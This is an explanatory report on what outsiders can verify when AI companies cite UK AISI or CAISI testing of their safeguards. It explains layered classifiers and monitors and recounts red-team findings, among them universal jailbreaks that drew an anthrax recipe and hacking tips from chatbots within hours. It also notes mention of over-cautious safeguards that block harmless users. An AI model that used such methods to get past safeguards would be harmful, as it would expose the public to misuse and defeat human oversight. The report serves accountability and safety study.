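# Government testing and AI companies' safeguard claims: what outsiders can and cannot verify

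## Safeguards and the government bodies that test them

AI companies use the word "safeguard" for any measure meant to stop people from misusing an AI model, for instance to get instructions for culturing a pathogen or code for breaking into a hospital's network. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers publish claims about how strong their safeguards are, and they often support these claims by saying that a government body took part in the testing. That body is usually either the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the US Department of Commerce. CAISI changed its name in the autumn of 2026.

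Most people who read such a claim are outsiders who have only the public documents and ordinary access to the product. They include customers, journalists, most academic researchers and nearly every other government. A safeguard is more complicated than the word suggests, and what outsiders can conclude from a government test depends a good deal on what the testers had access to.

### The layers of a safeguard system

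Suppose someone opens an account with a chatbot and asks how to make anthrax. The request goes to the company's servers, where the model runs, and meets several barriers there. Products differ in which barriers they have and in what order, but a well-defended one works roughly as follows.

The first safeguard is restricted access. Companies reserve some models, or some functions, for customers they have vetted, so people they haven't vetted may never reach them. Anthropic relied on this safeguard in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. According to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, Anthropic kept the model from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world.

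If the person has access, a classifier scans the request. The classifier is an automated system, separate from the model and often smaller and cheaper to run. It scores text for signs of a prohibited subject and blocks anything that scores above a threshold. The company sets the threshold, and a lower one stops more attackers but also blocks more legitimate users, such as microbiology students.

A request that passes the classifier reaches the model, which may still refuse it. In refusal training, the company rewards the model for declining harmful requests, but rewording a request can weaken this tendency to refuse. If the model starts to answer, a second classifier can check the text as it appears and stop it partway through. This helps with requests that looked harmless to the first classifier, perhaps because the user encoded them.

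The remaining barriers work over days or weeks. The company keeps records of conversations and searches them for patterns that no single message would reveal, such as a dangerous procedure split into forty harmless questions, or one account sending a thousand variations of the same request. It can then restrict or ban the account, though this does little to stop someone who can open another.

An example with invented figures illustrates how the layers depend on each other. Suppose one attempt in ten gets past the refusal training, and each of the two classifiers misses one harmful text in twenty. If the failures were independent, one attempt in 4,000 would get through (1/10 × 1/20 × 1/20). An attacker who automated 4,000 attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − (1 − 1/4,000)^4,000). If monitoring led to a ban after fifty attempts, the chance would fall to about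 1%. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, since a disguise that gets a request past one classifier may well get the answer past the other, so an attacker's real chances could be much higher than these.

The Indian Express describes four experts at UK AISI who put an anthrax request to a chatbot in several ways and received refusals. They then used their own algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts, and the chatbot eventually produced a list of materials and equipment and a step-by-step recipe. The New York Times, whose reporters wrote the article, agreed not to name the chatbot. The article does not establish whether a member of the public could have sent that many prompts before losing their account.

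This work is called red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail, as an attacker would. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of prohibited requests, so an attacker who has one does not need a new one for each request. Testers differ over how wide the range must be. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that it said generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

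Because nearly all of these layers run on the company's servers, the company can alter them at any time. It can lower a threshold or replace a classifier without changing the product's name or how it looks to the user. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can run the model on their own machines, where the company's classifiers and account bans don't apply. Only protections built into the weights remain, and those may not last. In October 2026 UK AISI reported on one such protection for protein models, removing dangerous material from the training data. It found the method effective, but not necessarily durable once someone trains the model further.

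### Capability tests and safeguard tests

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, while a safeguard evaluation measures how well the safeguards keep people from misusing it. Refusals can distort a capability test, because a model that declines to write an attack program scores the same as one that cannot write it. Testers therefore often work with a helpful-only model, a variant from which the developer has removed the refusals. In a safeguard test, the refusals, classifiers and monitoring should all be on, as they will be for customers, and testers should try hard to get past them.

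A model that completes an attack once has shown that it can, and a red team that gets past the safeguards once has shown that they can fail. A red team that does not get through has shown only that its own methods did not work in the time it had.

UK AISI's best-known result of 2026 is about the hacking capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* was published six days after Anthropic announced the model and covers two kinds of exercise. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The other exercise was a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model attacks from start to finish. The range, called "The Last Ones", imitates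 a corporate network and takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Three successes in ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate (a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 7% to 65%), but a single success would have shown that the model had the ability. The institute's range had no defenders and little of the defensive software that real companies run, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access to the network, but that it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended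 ones. The model failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial control systems. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes the institute's results from May for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10.

These numbers don't measure safeguards. The testers directed the model to attack, gave it network access, and reported no attempt to get past a refusal or a classifier. The result shows why Mythos Preview needs strong protection, but not whether it has any. Even though a government ran the test and published it in detail, it doesn't support a claim that a public product is hard to misuse.

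For comparison, The Indian Express also reports that in a safeguard test, the same institute's red team got past the protections on OpenAI's then-newest ChatGPT model and obtained hacking tips in about six hours. Determining how good the tips were would require a capability test.

One test can measure both capability and refusals. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both peaceful and harmful uses, which Scale AI developed with the American centre and tried on about 30 models. On capability, the models answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67% correctly. On refusals, Scale found that models mostly answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dual-use. This result is mixed, because many people who ask such questions have good reasons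 to.

Companies usually publish their results in a system card, the report on a model's capabilities, risks and safeguards that accompanies its release. These reports are long. In Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, the chapter on cyber capabilities begins on page 47, and the passage on external testing of the model's autonomy takes up about two pages. A sentence about a government tester can easily appear among results on both capabilities and safeguards, so readers have to check which it refers to.

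### The two institutes

UK AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting at which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, how fast their systems were improving. Sunak announced the institute that November at an international summit at Bletchley Park. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when it became the AI Security Institute. The institute says on its website that it has £66 million in funding per financial year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before their release. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports an additional £120 million for the institute in the autumn Budget.

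The institute has no regulatory power. It cannot require a company to submit a model, and it does not approve or ban models. Companies cooperate voluntarily. There is no pass mark, so a company can truthfully say that UK AISI tested its model even if the testers broke its safeguards. The Indian Express reports that the institute's staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested. It is less clear how much the testers know about the companies' work. The same article says they receive no information about how the top models are trained, while the institute says it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both may be true of different companies or different matters. By October 2026 the institute's role was being debated in Westminster, and *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described it as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation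 grew louder.

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says its testing follows the model of the British and European institutes, which the firm credits with "direct oversight and review" of frontier models (the most capable ones). "Review" is a fair description of UK AISI's work, but "oversight" suggests an authority that neither it nor CAISI has. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, which by May 2026 covered Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

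On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the order directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for engaging with developers before they release frontier models widely. In the autumn, after a further order told officials to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its earlier agreements and evaluations carry the old name. In late November 2026, the remit on the website of its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, still consisted of voluntary agreements, unclassified evaluations and help with voluntary standards (NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards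 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). The evaluations are to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre is also meant to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so the body that examines the companies' models also defends their interests abroad.

The centre is small for such a list. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. It had no permanent head at the time. One director had lost the job within days of his appointment in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics in the story fear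 that findings could now be softened to suit the industry, while others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. The story also reports that research was no longer being published, but the centre still put its name to the DualChem benchmark and, in October, to guidance on incidents during AI training, which ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes. In August, Congress had begun asking about the halt in public reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, which are the documents an outsider would most want.

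### What an outsider may want to verify

When a company announces that one of these bodies helped to test its safeguards, an outsider may want to check whether the testing took place, what the testers found, and whether the finding supports the company's claim about the product on sale. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The British institute itself confirmed that it had tested Mythos Preview's hacking skills, and it published what it found, including the number of attempts. Suppose a company now cited a test of that quality to support a claim that a chatbot open to everyone was safe from misuse by hackers. The reader would still need to know whether the testers had attacked the safeguards at all, and whether those same safeguards are now running on the company's servers.

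## What a statement about government testing asserts

Companies usually describe a government test of their safeguards in a sentence or two. An outsider can work out how much that description establishes by asking seven questions about the test.

1. Who did the testing, and when? If the company names the tester, a reader can look for that body's own account. The date matters because a flaw found before release can delay the release or change the product, while a flaw found later has been within reach of the public.
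2. Which configuration did they test? The tested configuration is the exact model version, safeguards and settings that the evaluator received. A result for a prototype may not hold for the product on sale.
3. What access did they have? An evaluator who can see a classifier's score learns something from every failed attempt, whereas a customer sees only a refusal.
4. How much effort did they put in? Hours, people and the number of attempts all count here. Finding nothing in an afternoon means much less than finding nothing in a month.
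5. What did they find? A full answer gives the number of failures, their seriousness, and what the testers counted as a failure.
6. What did the company change, and did anyone test the changes? A repair can fail, or it can open a gap somewhere else.
7. Who reports all this? A company has a commercial interest in the result and chooses what to include. If the evaluator publishes its own account, readers can compare the two.

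Answering one question fully doesn't make up for leaving another unanswered. If a company names UK AISI, gives the dates and lists everything the testers could see, but doesn't say what they found, outsiders can't tell whether the testers found no failures or many.

### Four common wordings

A company that has "shared" a model with an institute has given the institute access to it. The institute may then have spent weeks attacking the model, asked it a few standard questions, or not yet tested it.

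"Worked with" is looser still. Anthropic says its work with the two institutes began as "initial consultations" and grew into continuous testing of its systems, and "worked with" would have been accurate at both stages.

Readers can learn from the phrase "tested by" that an evaluation took place, but not whether the testers measured the model's capabilities or attacked its safeguards, or how either test turned out. OpenAI was more specific in its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, which stated that CAISI and UK AISI had early access to the model and evaluated its cyber, biological and chemical capabilities "as well as safeguards". Readers of that sentence know who tested the model, roughly when, and that the testing covered both capabilities and safeguards.

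"Agrees that" sounds strongest because a government appears to vouch for the safeguards, but the company chose the words. A reader cannot tell what question the officials were answering or whether they attached conditions that the company left out. OpenAI published a sentence of this type in September 2025, in one of the most detailed accounts of government testing that any company had given by then.

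### The posts of 12 September 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of its work with both institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers two projects, one with each institute.

OpenAI's project with UK AISI began in May 2025. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's safeguards on biological misuse, including those in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on websites and in software for its user. OpenAI gave them prototypes of unreleased safeguards, helpful-only models and its internal policy on biological misuse. The testers could also read the reasoning of the monitor, a separate AI model that checks conversations for dangerous content. OpenAI switched off some protections, including the system that bans accounts, so that the testers could probe one part at a time. Real attackers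 have none of these advantages, as OpenAI points out, and some of the failures UK AISI found would be much harder for them to reach.

In each round, UK AISI attacked a prototype and OpenAI then strengthened it. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI produced "more than a dozen" detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by changing how it enforced its policies, and to others by training its classifiers further.

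OpenAI's system cards from that summer give more precise figures. The July card for ChatGPT Agent reports four rounds of testing and seven universal attacks. The passage first mentions both institutes, then credits the attacks to "they", which appears to mean UK AISI. The first tests used an older model, o3, with an earlier set of safeguards, and the attacks also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to give the institute the updated system for further testing. In August, OpenAI reported that UK AISI had found several more ways past GPT-5's built-in refusals. The monitor flagged the resulting outputs, but one jailbreak got past every layer, and OpenAI wrote that it "is being patched". The September post doesn't state whether the seven attacks are among the "more than a dozen" reports, or whether the August patch worked.

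None of these documents gives how many hours UK AISI worked. OpenAI does give hours for its private testers. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours on ChatGPT Agent and 80 on GPT-5. Another 19 contractors with biology doctorates spent about 380 hours on GPT-5 and reported 46 potential jailbreaks, or about one for every eight hours. Without the government testers' hours, outsiders cannot calculate a similar rate for them.

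OpenAI also decided what counted as a failure. UK AISI tested for biological misuse "as defined by OpenAI's policies", and for the ChatGPT Agent work OpenAI supplied the queries. This is practical, because both sides need to agree on when an attack has worked, and the company knows what it is trying to block. But the test therefore measured how well OpenAI enforced its own rules, and a model that gave out something dangerous would have passed if those rules allowed it.

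The CAISI project concerned a different kind of danger. CAISI had evaluated the capabilities of OpenAI's models for more than a year, and in July 2025 it examined the security of ChatGPT Agent. It used early access to learn how the system was built, and later red-teamed the released product. It found two flaws that, under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used to take control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and to impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but after further analysis it built an attack that worked about 50% of the time. It told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

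OpenAI does not say how many trials the 50% is based on. Five successes in ten, for example, would be compatible with a true rate from about 24% to 76%, though an attack that works even a quarter of the time is a serious problem. OpenAI also does not say how long the flaws had been in the released product. These flaws exposed ChatGPT's users to outside attackers, so fixing them quickly is not evidence about whether the users themselves could get help with a biological weapon. A reader who remembers only that CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, found problems and saw them fixed could easily mistake this for evidence about the safeguards against biological misuse.

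Details like these can change when others report them. *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*, a CyberScoop article, attributes the first, mistaken judgement about the two flaws to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI had attributed it to CAISI. The article also says government researchers received access to training data, which neither company lists in its post.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is mostly about Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic uses to detect and stop jailbreaks. Both institutes evaluated several versions before release, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and testing continued afterwards. Anthropic gave them safeguard prototypes, helpful-only models, and models with protections ranging from none to all. It also shared its documentation, including known vulnerabilities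 and the specific requests it prohibits, and let the testers see the classifiers' scores directly.

Anthropic lists five kinds of weakness that the government testers found. It patched one group of flaws that had let text past the classifiers entirely. One universal jailbreak led it to restructure its safeguard architecture, because a patch for that single attack would have left similar ones open. Another, which the testers had produced with an automated system, was recent enough that Anthropic was still using it to improve its defences. Anthropic doesn't say how many hours the testing took, how many vulnerabilities the testers found in total, or which institute found what.

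The two institutes published much less. UK AISI's companion post, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, confirms the collaborations and the "in-depth model access", then refers readers to the companies' websites. NIST, CAISI's parent body, followed on 25 September with a three-paragraph note, *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), which also refers readers to the company posts. The table sorts the contents of these four September statements.

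| What the government body confirms itself | What only the company says | What nobody states |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI: it works with both companies to find weaknesses and strengthen safeguards. | OpenAI: the work covered ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, from May to August 2025. Anthropic: it covered classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. | The date of each test and the exact version tested. |
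| UK AISI: both companies gave it in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards. | Both companies: prototypes, helpful-only models and internal policies. OpenAI: also the monitor's reasoning, and account bans switched off. Anthropic: also classifier scores. | Whether the institutes asked for anything that they didn't get. |
| Nothing about effort. | OpenAI: meetings about once a week. Anthropic: daily contact during critical phases. | Hours, number of testers, number of attempts. |
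| NIST: CAISI worked with both companies to identify security issues. | OpenAI: more than a dozen reports from UK AISI, and two flaws from CAISI with an attack that worked about 50% of the time. Anthropic: five kinds of weakness. | How serious most of the flaws were, how many trials lie behind the 50%, and which institute found which of Anthropic's weaknesses. |
| NIST: the company posts describe "concrete security improvements" that resulted from CAISI's work. | OpenAI: CAISI's two flaws fixed within one business day. Anthropic: patches and a restructured architecture. | Which repairs the institutes retested, and with what result. |
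| Nothing about the overall strength of either company's safeguards. | OpenAI: in UK AISI's view, its safeguards became substantially stronger. | Whether either institute considers the safeguards strong enough for the products on sale. |

The left-hand column contains little, but an outsider can rely on it. UK AISI's confirmation of deep access is valuable because access is easy to exaggerate. Both government bodies also referred readers to the company posts, so the companies are unlikely to have invented anything important, since the officials who did the testing would have known. But an official can be satisfied with a company's account and still think it omits something a customer would want to know.

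OpenAI and Anthropic deserve credit for how much they disclosed. Saying that they had "worked with" a government would have been enough to gain prestige, but they also described attacks that beat their defences. This is good evidence that the testing was real and that the testers had room to do it properly. OpenAI's admission in the GPT-5 card is especially persuasive, because the company was releasing a model while still fixing a known way past all its protections. *Risky Business*, from the biosecurity organisation NTI, praised the detailed system card and external red-teaming for ChatGPT Agent as "valuable transparency". However, the companies chose which failures to describe, and they had already dealt with most of them.

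### A government's view in a company's words

Only one sentence in OpenAI's post reports a government's judgement. In it, OpenAI writes that "UK AISI's view is that" the joint work "substantially strengthened" OpenAI's full set of protections.

"Strengthened" means stronger than in May 2025, and OpenAI published no measurement of how strong the safeguards were then. Weak safeguards can improve a great deal and still be weak, so even if the sentence accurately reports UK AISI's opinion, the institute has not called the safeguards strong, or adequate for a product anyone can use.

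It is also unclear where UK AISI's view ends. OpenAI then writes that, towards the end of the work, universal attacks on the full system took sophisticated techniques, and that developing them set off many of the monitor's flags. It concludes that a malicious user who tried this would probably attract attention and eventually lose their account. Readers may well take all of this as UK AISI's opinion, but OpenAI attributes only the first sentence to it. A month earlier, in the GPT-5 card, OpenAI made almost the same prediction in its own name about the jailbreak that got past every layer. The prediction is therefore probably OpenAI's, although UK AISI may share it.

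The difference matters because OpenAI had switched off account bans for at least part of UK AISI's testing. The testers could set off flags, but in that part OpenAI inferred that a ban would follow. OpenAI does have separate evidence for this inference. While preparing ChatGPT Agent, it sent two days of red-teaming traffic through its normal enforcement process, and its reviewers banned every active red-teamer's account. OpenAI does not identify those red-teamers, and people who attack a system openly for two days are probably easier to catch than someone trying to hide.

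UK AISI's companion post describes the collaboration as successful but offers no opinion on the strength of anyone's safeguards. The institute came closest to such an opinion in December 2025, when its *Frontier AI Trends Report* described "significant progress" in the safeguards of "certain AI systems", particularly against biological misuse. The report credited extra layers of protection at several companies, giving an OpenAI training method as one example. It also compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert red-teamer needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public universal jailbreak on the older system, while the newer one took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

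These findings are consistent with OpenAI's sentence, but they don't confirm it. UK AISI did not name the two systems, which may come from different companies, while OpenAI was describing changes to its own safeguards over about three months. The institute also reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. It said that progress was uneven and that some very recent systems were still vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks. OpenAI's sentence includes none of these qualifications, and an outsider cannot tell which apply to OpenAI's products.

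The lack of a matching public statement from UK AISI isn't a sign that OpenAI misreported the institute's view. UK AISI explained in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that until then it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, so a public verdict on one company's safeguards would have been unusual. The institute also directed readers to OpenAI's post on the day it appeared, which would be odd if it thought the post misrepresented its view. By spring 2026, UK AISI was publishing its own evaluations of named models, including one of the hacking capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But the institute's opinion from September 2025 is public only in OpenAI's wording.

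### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the date of a test

For almost five months in 2025, Google faced questions about whether UK AISI had tested its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the meaning of the eventual answer depended on a date.

The questions arose from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that Google and other companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it, taking account of external evaluations "as appropriate", and to explain "how, if at all" outside bodies such as governments take part in the assessment. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report, as Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune two weeks later.

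The campaign group PauseAI describes what followed in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. On 9 April Google said it had done its own testing before release, but it did not answer Fortune's direct questions about UK AISI's involvement. On 16 April Google published a model card, its equivalent of a system card, with no mention of external testing. Twelve days later it added a reference to "third party external testers" but did not name them. In July a member of parliament asked the British government whether Google had kept its promises. According to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), the minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that UK AISI was in discussions with all the major developers.

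On 29 August PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, quotes Google's reply that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI" as part of its development process, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception".

Google gave the same statement to TIME, but also told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI only after releasing the model on 25 March. The two statements are compatible because the first contains no date, but most people would conclude from it that UK AISI had examined the model before the public could use it. By early April, Google had offered the model to all of its free users, who numbered hundreds of millions. If UK AISI had then found a serious gap in the safeguards, all of those people would already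 have had access to the model.

This date comes from Google, and TIME quotes no confirmation from UK AISI. "After 25 March" could also mean the next day or months later. Google told TIME only that it had shared the model. It claimed in the other statement that the institute had carried out safety checks, but did not say what the checks covered or what the results were.

PauseAI concluded that Google had broken its promise to explain the role of governments, while Google said it was fulfilling its commitments. The promise, as PauseAI quotes it, sets no deadline and doesn't require any government testing before release. Google could have kept it in March by stating in one sentence that no government had yet tested the model. Google's critics have a strong case about the delay, because readers needed the information when they were deciding whether to trust the new model.

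The disagreement was also about what counts as a release. Google's head of product for Gemini had described the March version as "experimental" and said a safety report would follow at the production launch. On that view, a government test in April could still have come before the release. The parliamentarians answered that a model anyone can use has been deployed, whatever its label.

Testing after release still has value. CAISI found the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent by attacking the released product, and testing a live product avoids some of the doubt about whether a prototype behaved the same way. But a company can't use such a test to show that the product was safe to launch. In PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), Baroness Kidron, a signatory, argued that voluntary promises work only if they are transparent, and that people need to know the timeline and who did the testing.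 The letter asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, and to publish for every release the names of the government agencies and other outside testers, with the exact dates of their work.

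## Whether the tested system is the one the public uses

Google's critics asked for the exact date of every government test, but a reader also needs to know which system the testers had. Companies change their safeguards between a test and the release, and again afterwards, so a result that was right for the version UK AISI attacked can be wrong for the one customers use. OpenAI's 2026 releases show how this happens, because OpenAI described both the institute's findings and its own response.

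### From the test to the product

Evaluators test the configuration a company gives them, often before the product is finished. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that UK AISI and CAISI each received a "representative launch checkpoint" for capability tests before the model's release in April 2026. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training, and "representative" presumably means that OpenAI thought it close enough to the final version. The test setup may also differ from the product. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that private testers of that model, the next one, used a custom interface that "mirrors product behavior". If the interface mirrors the product imperfectly, or someone leaves a setting wrong, testers may find a weakness that customers never encounter or miss one that they will. Configuration mistakes happen in ordinary work. In September 2026,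 OpenAI corrected the health scores in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) because it had misconfigured the original evaluation.

Whether a flaw found in testing also affects the public product depends on which safeguards were running during the test. In 2025, for example, OpenAI turned off account bans for part of UK AISI's work, so an attack that succeeded there might have gotten a real attacker banned.

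Once the company changes its safeguards in response to a test, the results apply to a system it no longer plans to sell. The change may stop only the attack the testers reported, or a whole family of similar ones. It may also open a gap elsewhere, or block so many legitimate requests that the company soon loosens it. The earlier good results therefore need rechecking as much as the bad ones.

A company can retest a repaired safeguard without outside help by replaying the old attack, but this only shows whether the repair works against that attack. To learn whether the safeguards have become harder to beat, the retest must have skilled people look for a way around the repair. A company that reports only that the old attack now fails has not shown that a new one would take longer to find than the old one did.

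A released product usually consists of several systems. GPT-5.6, for example, is three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI gave Sol and Terra activation classifiers, which monitor a model's internal signals for signs that a harmful answer is coming, but did not give them to Luna. It trains these classifiers separately for each model, so a test on Sol is weak evidence about Terra.

The safeguards also depend on the account. OpenAI lets vetted security workers use Astra under a looser setting called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's tests of defensive work include tasks that involve building a demonstration exploit. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also makes the model refuse more than usual for accounts it considers risky. A government tester who attacks from an ordinary account could cause OpenAI to consider it risky, and would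 then face a stricter product than a new customer would.

Safeguards keep changing after release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 with deliberately cautious cyber safeguards and said it would continue to reduce their effect on harmless users. A company can also replace a classifier without changing the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5.

A model can also change while keeping the same name. OpenAI warns in its cards that scores for older models come from their latest versions. On a set of difficult requests about violent wrongdoing, OpenAI rated 97.9% of GPT-5.5's answers as safe in the April card and 94.0% in the July card. On self-harm, the figure fell from 95.9% to 91.7%. The scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on these two sets are identical in both cards, so OpenAI probably reran the tests only on GPT-5.5. The drops could come from a changed model, a change in scoring or chance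 variation between runs, and outsiders cannot tell which.

### GPT-5.5: a repair that UK AISI could not check

UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking before release. Its red-teamers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied. The jailbreak also worked when the model carried out multi-step tasks as an agent. This is probably the six-hour break that The Indian Express reported.

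OpenAI then made "several updates" to the safeguards and released the model without UK AISI having verified the final configuration. The institute would normally have attacked the updated system, but OpenAI writes that "a configuration issue in the version provided" prevented verification.

In the next paragraph of the card, OpenAI reports that the final launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks "from these campaigns". The phrase is easy to misread, because it refers to campaigns by other outside red-teamers, which OpenAI describes under a separate heading. OpenAI does not say whether it replayed UK AISI's jailbreak against the final configuration, although it could have done so without the institute. The public record therefore does not show whether the updates blocked the universal jailbreak.

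Press reports of UK AISI's own account agree with OpenAI's on the main facts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a universal jailbreak that worked on all the queries OpenAI provided, later updates, and a configuration issue that prevented verification of the final version. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* also reports the six hours. So OpenAI did not soften the finding, and readers had a source besides the company, which they lacked for the institute's opinion in September 2025.

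The Decoder says the configuration issue was in the "deployed version", OpenAI says it was in the "version provided", and Digital Watch does not say where it was. If the fault affected only UK AISI's copy, the institute lost its chance to check the repair, but customers may have been unaffected. If it was in the deployed product, customers may have been using a system with faulty safeguards. OpenAI's phrase is first-hand and The Decoder's is a journalist's paraphrase, so the fault was more likely in UK AISI's copy. Neither OpenAI nor The Decoder explains what the issue was. It could have left a safeguard off, making the system look weaker than it was, or added a block that customers would not have, making it look stronger.

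A fault in a test setup is an ordinary accident, and OpenAI deserves credit for mentioning it. But OpenAI could simply have supplied a corrected version, and UK AISI could have published the result of testing it, even weeks later. No title in UK AISI's list of posts up to 26 October 2026 mentions a retest of GPT-5.5.

### GPT-5.6: new jailbreaks in every round

UK AISI tested GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026, in rounds. UK AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the system, and UK AISI attacked it again. Each later round therefore tested the repaired system, whereas the GPT-5.5 work had ended without such a test.

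UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round of testing up to the release, often within hours. Some of them let the model carry out long tasks, including finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, without seeming to reduce its performance on public hacking benchmarks. The testers could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and could see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Real attackers lack this information and would probably need longer, but nobody has published how much longer.

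OpenAI worried most about these attacks. It argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, so an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each one will struggle. A universal jailbreak that lasts through a long task and leaves the model's skill intact removes that obstacle. OpenAI concedes that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and aims to make finding one take "considerable time and effort". A few hours of expert work with privileged access is hard to reconcile with that aim, although OpenAI can reply that an attacker would still have to avoid account bans and complete the other steps of a real attack.

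OpenAI does not confirm that every repair of a jailbreak reported by UK AISI succeeded, or that the institute retested the last repairs. It writes only that by launch it "has worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks". It makes a stronger claim about the four private organisations that tested the same model for over a month, writing that all their findings "were mitigated before launch". The difference may only reflect who drafted the two paragraphs.

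OpenAI then reports that UK AISI "expects further red teaming to surface similar jailbreaks". The institute took the repairs into account and still expected the same kind of attack to work again on the system OpenAI was about to sell, so its forecast is more useful to a customer than the list of past failures. OpenAI published this forecast, as it did the favourable opinion of September 2025, but the forecast is easier to believe because a company has little reason to invent a prediction that its own safeguards will fail.

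The paragraph is on page 77 of the card. On the first page, OpenAI calls the GPT-5.6 safeguards "our most robust yet", and its six-point summary omits the institute's finding. The safeguards may well have been OpenAI's best and still have failed within hours.

In September, OpenAI gave two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, what it called "the same set of safeguards" as their GPT-5.6 namesakes. The new models were themselves better at refusing, however. When OpenAI tested models without the surrounding safeguards on a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Sol resisted 79.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 59.0%. UK AISI's July results are thus a reason to be cautious about the newer pair, but they do not establish whether the same jailbreaks would work on them.

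### GPT-6 Astra: tests with the safeguards off

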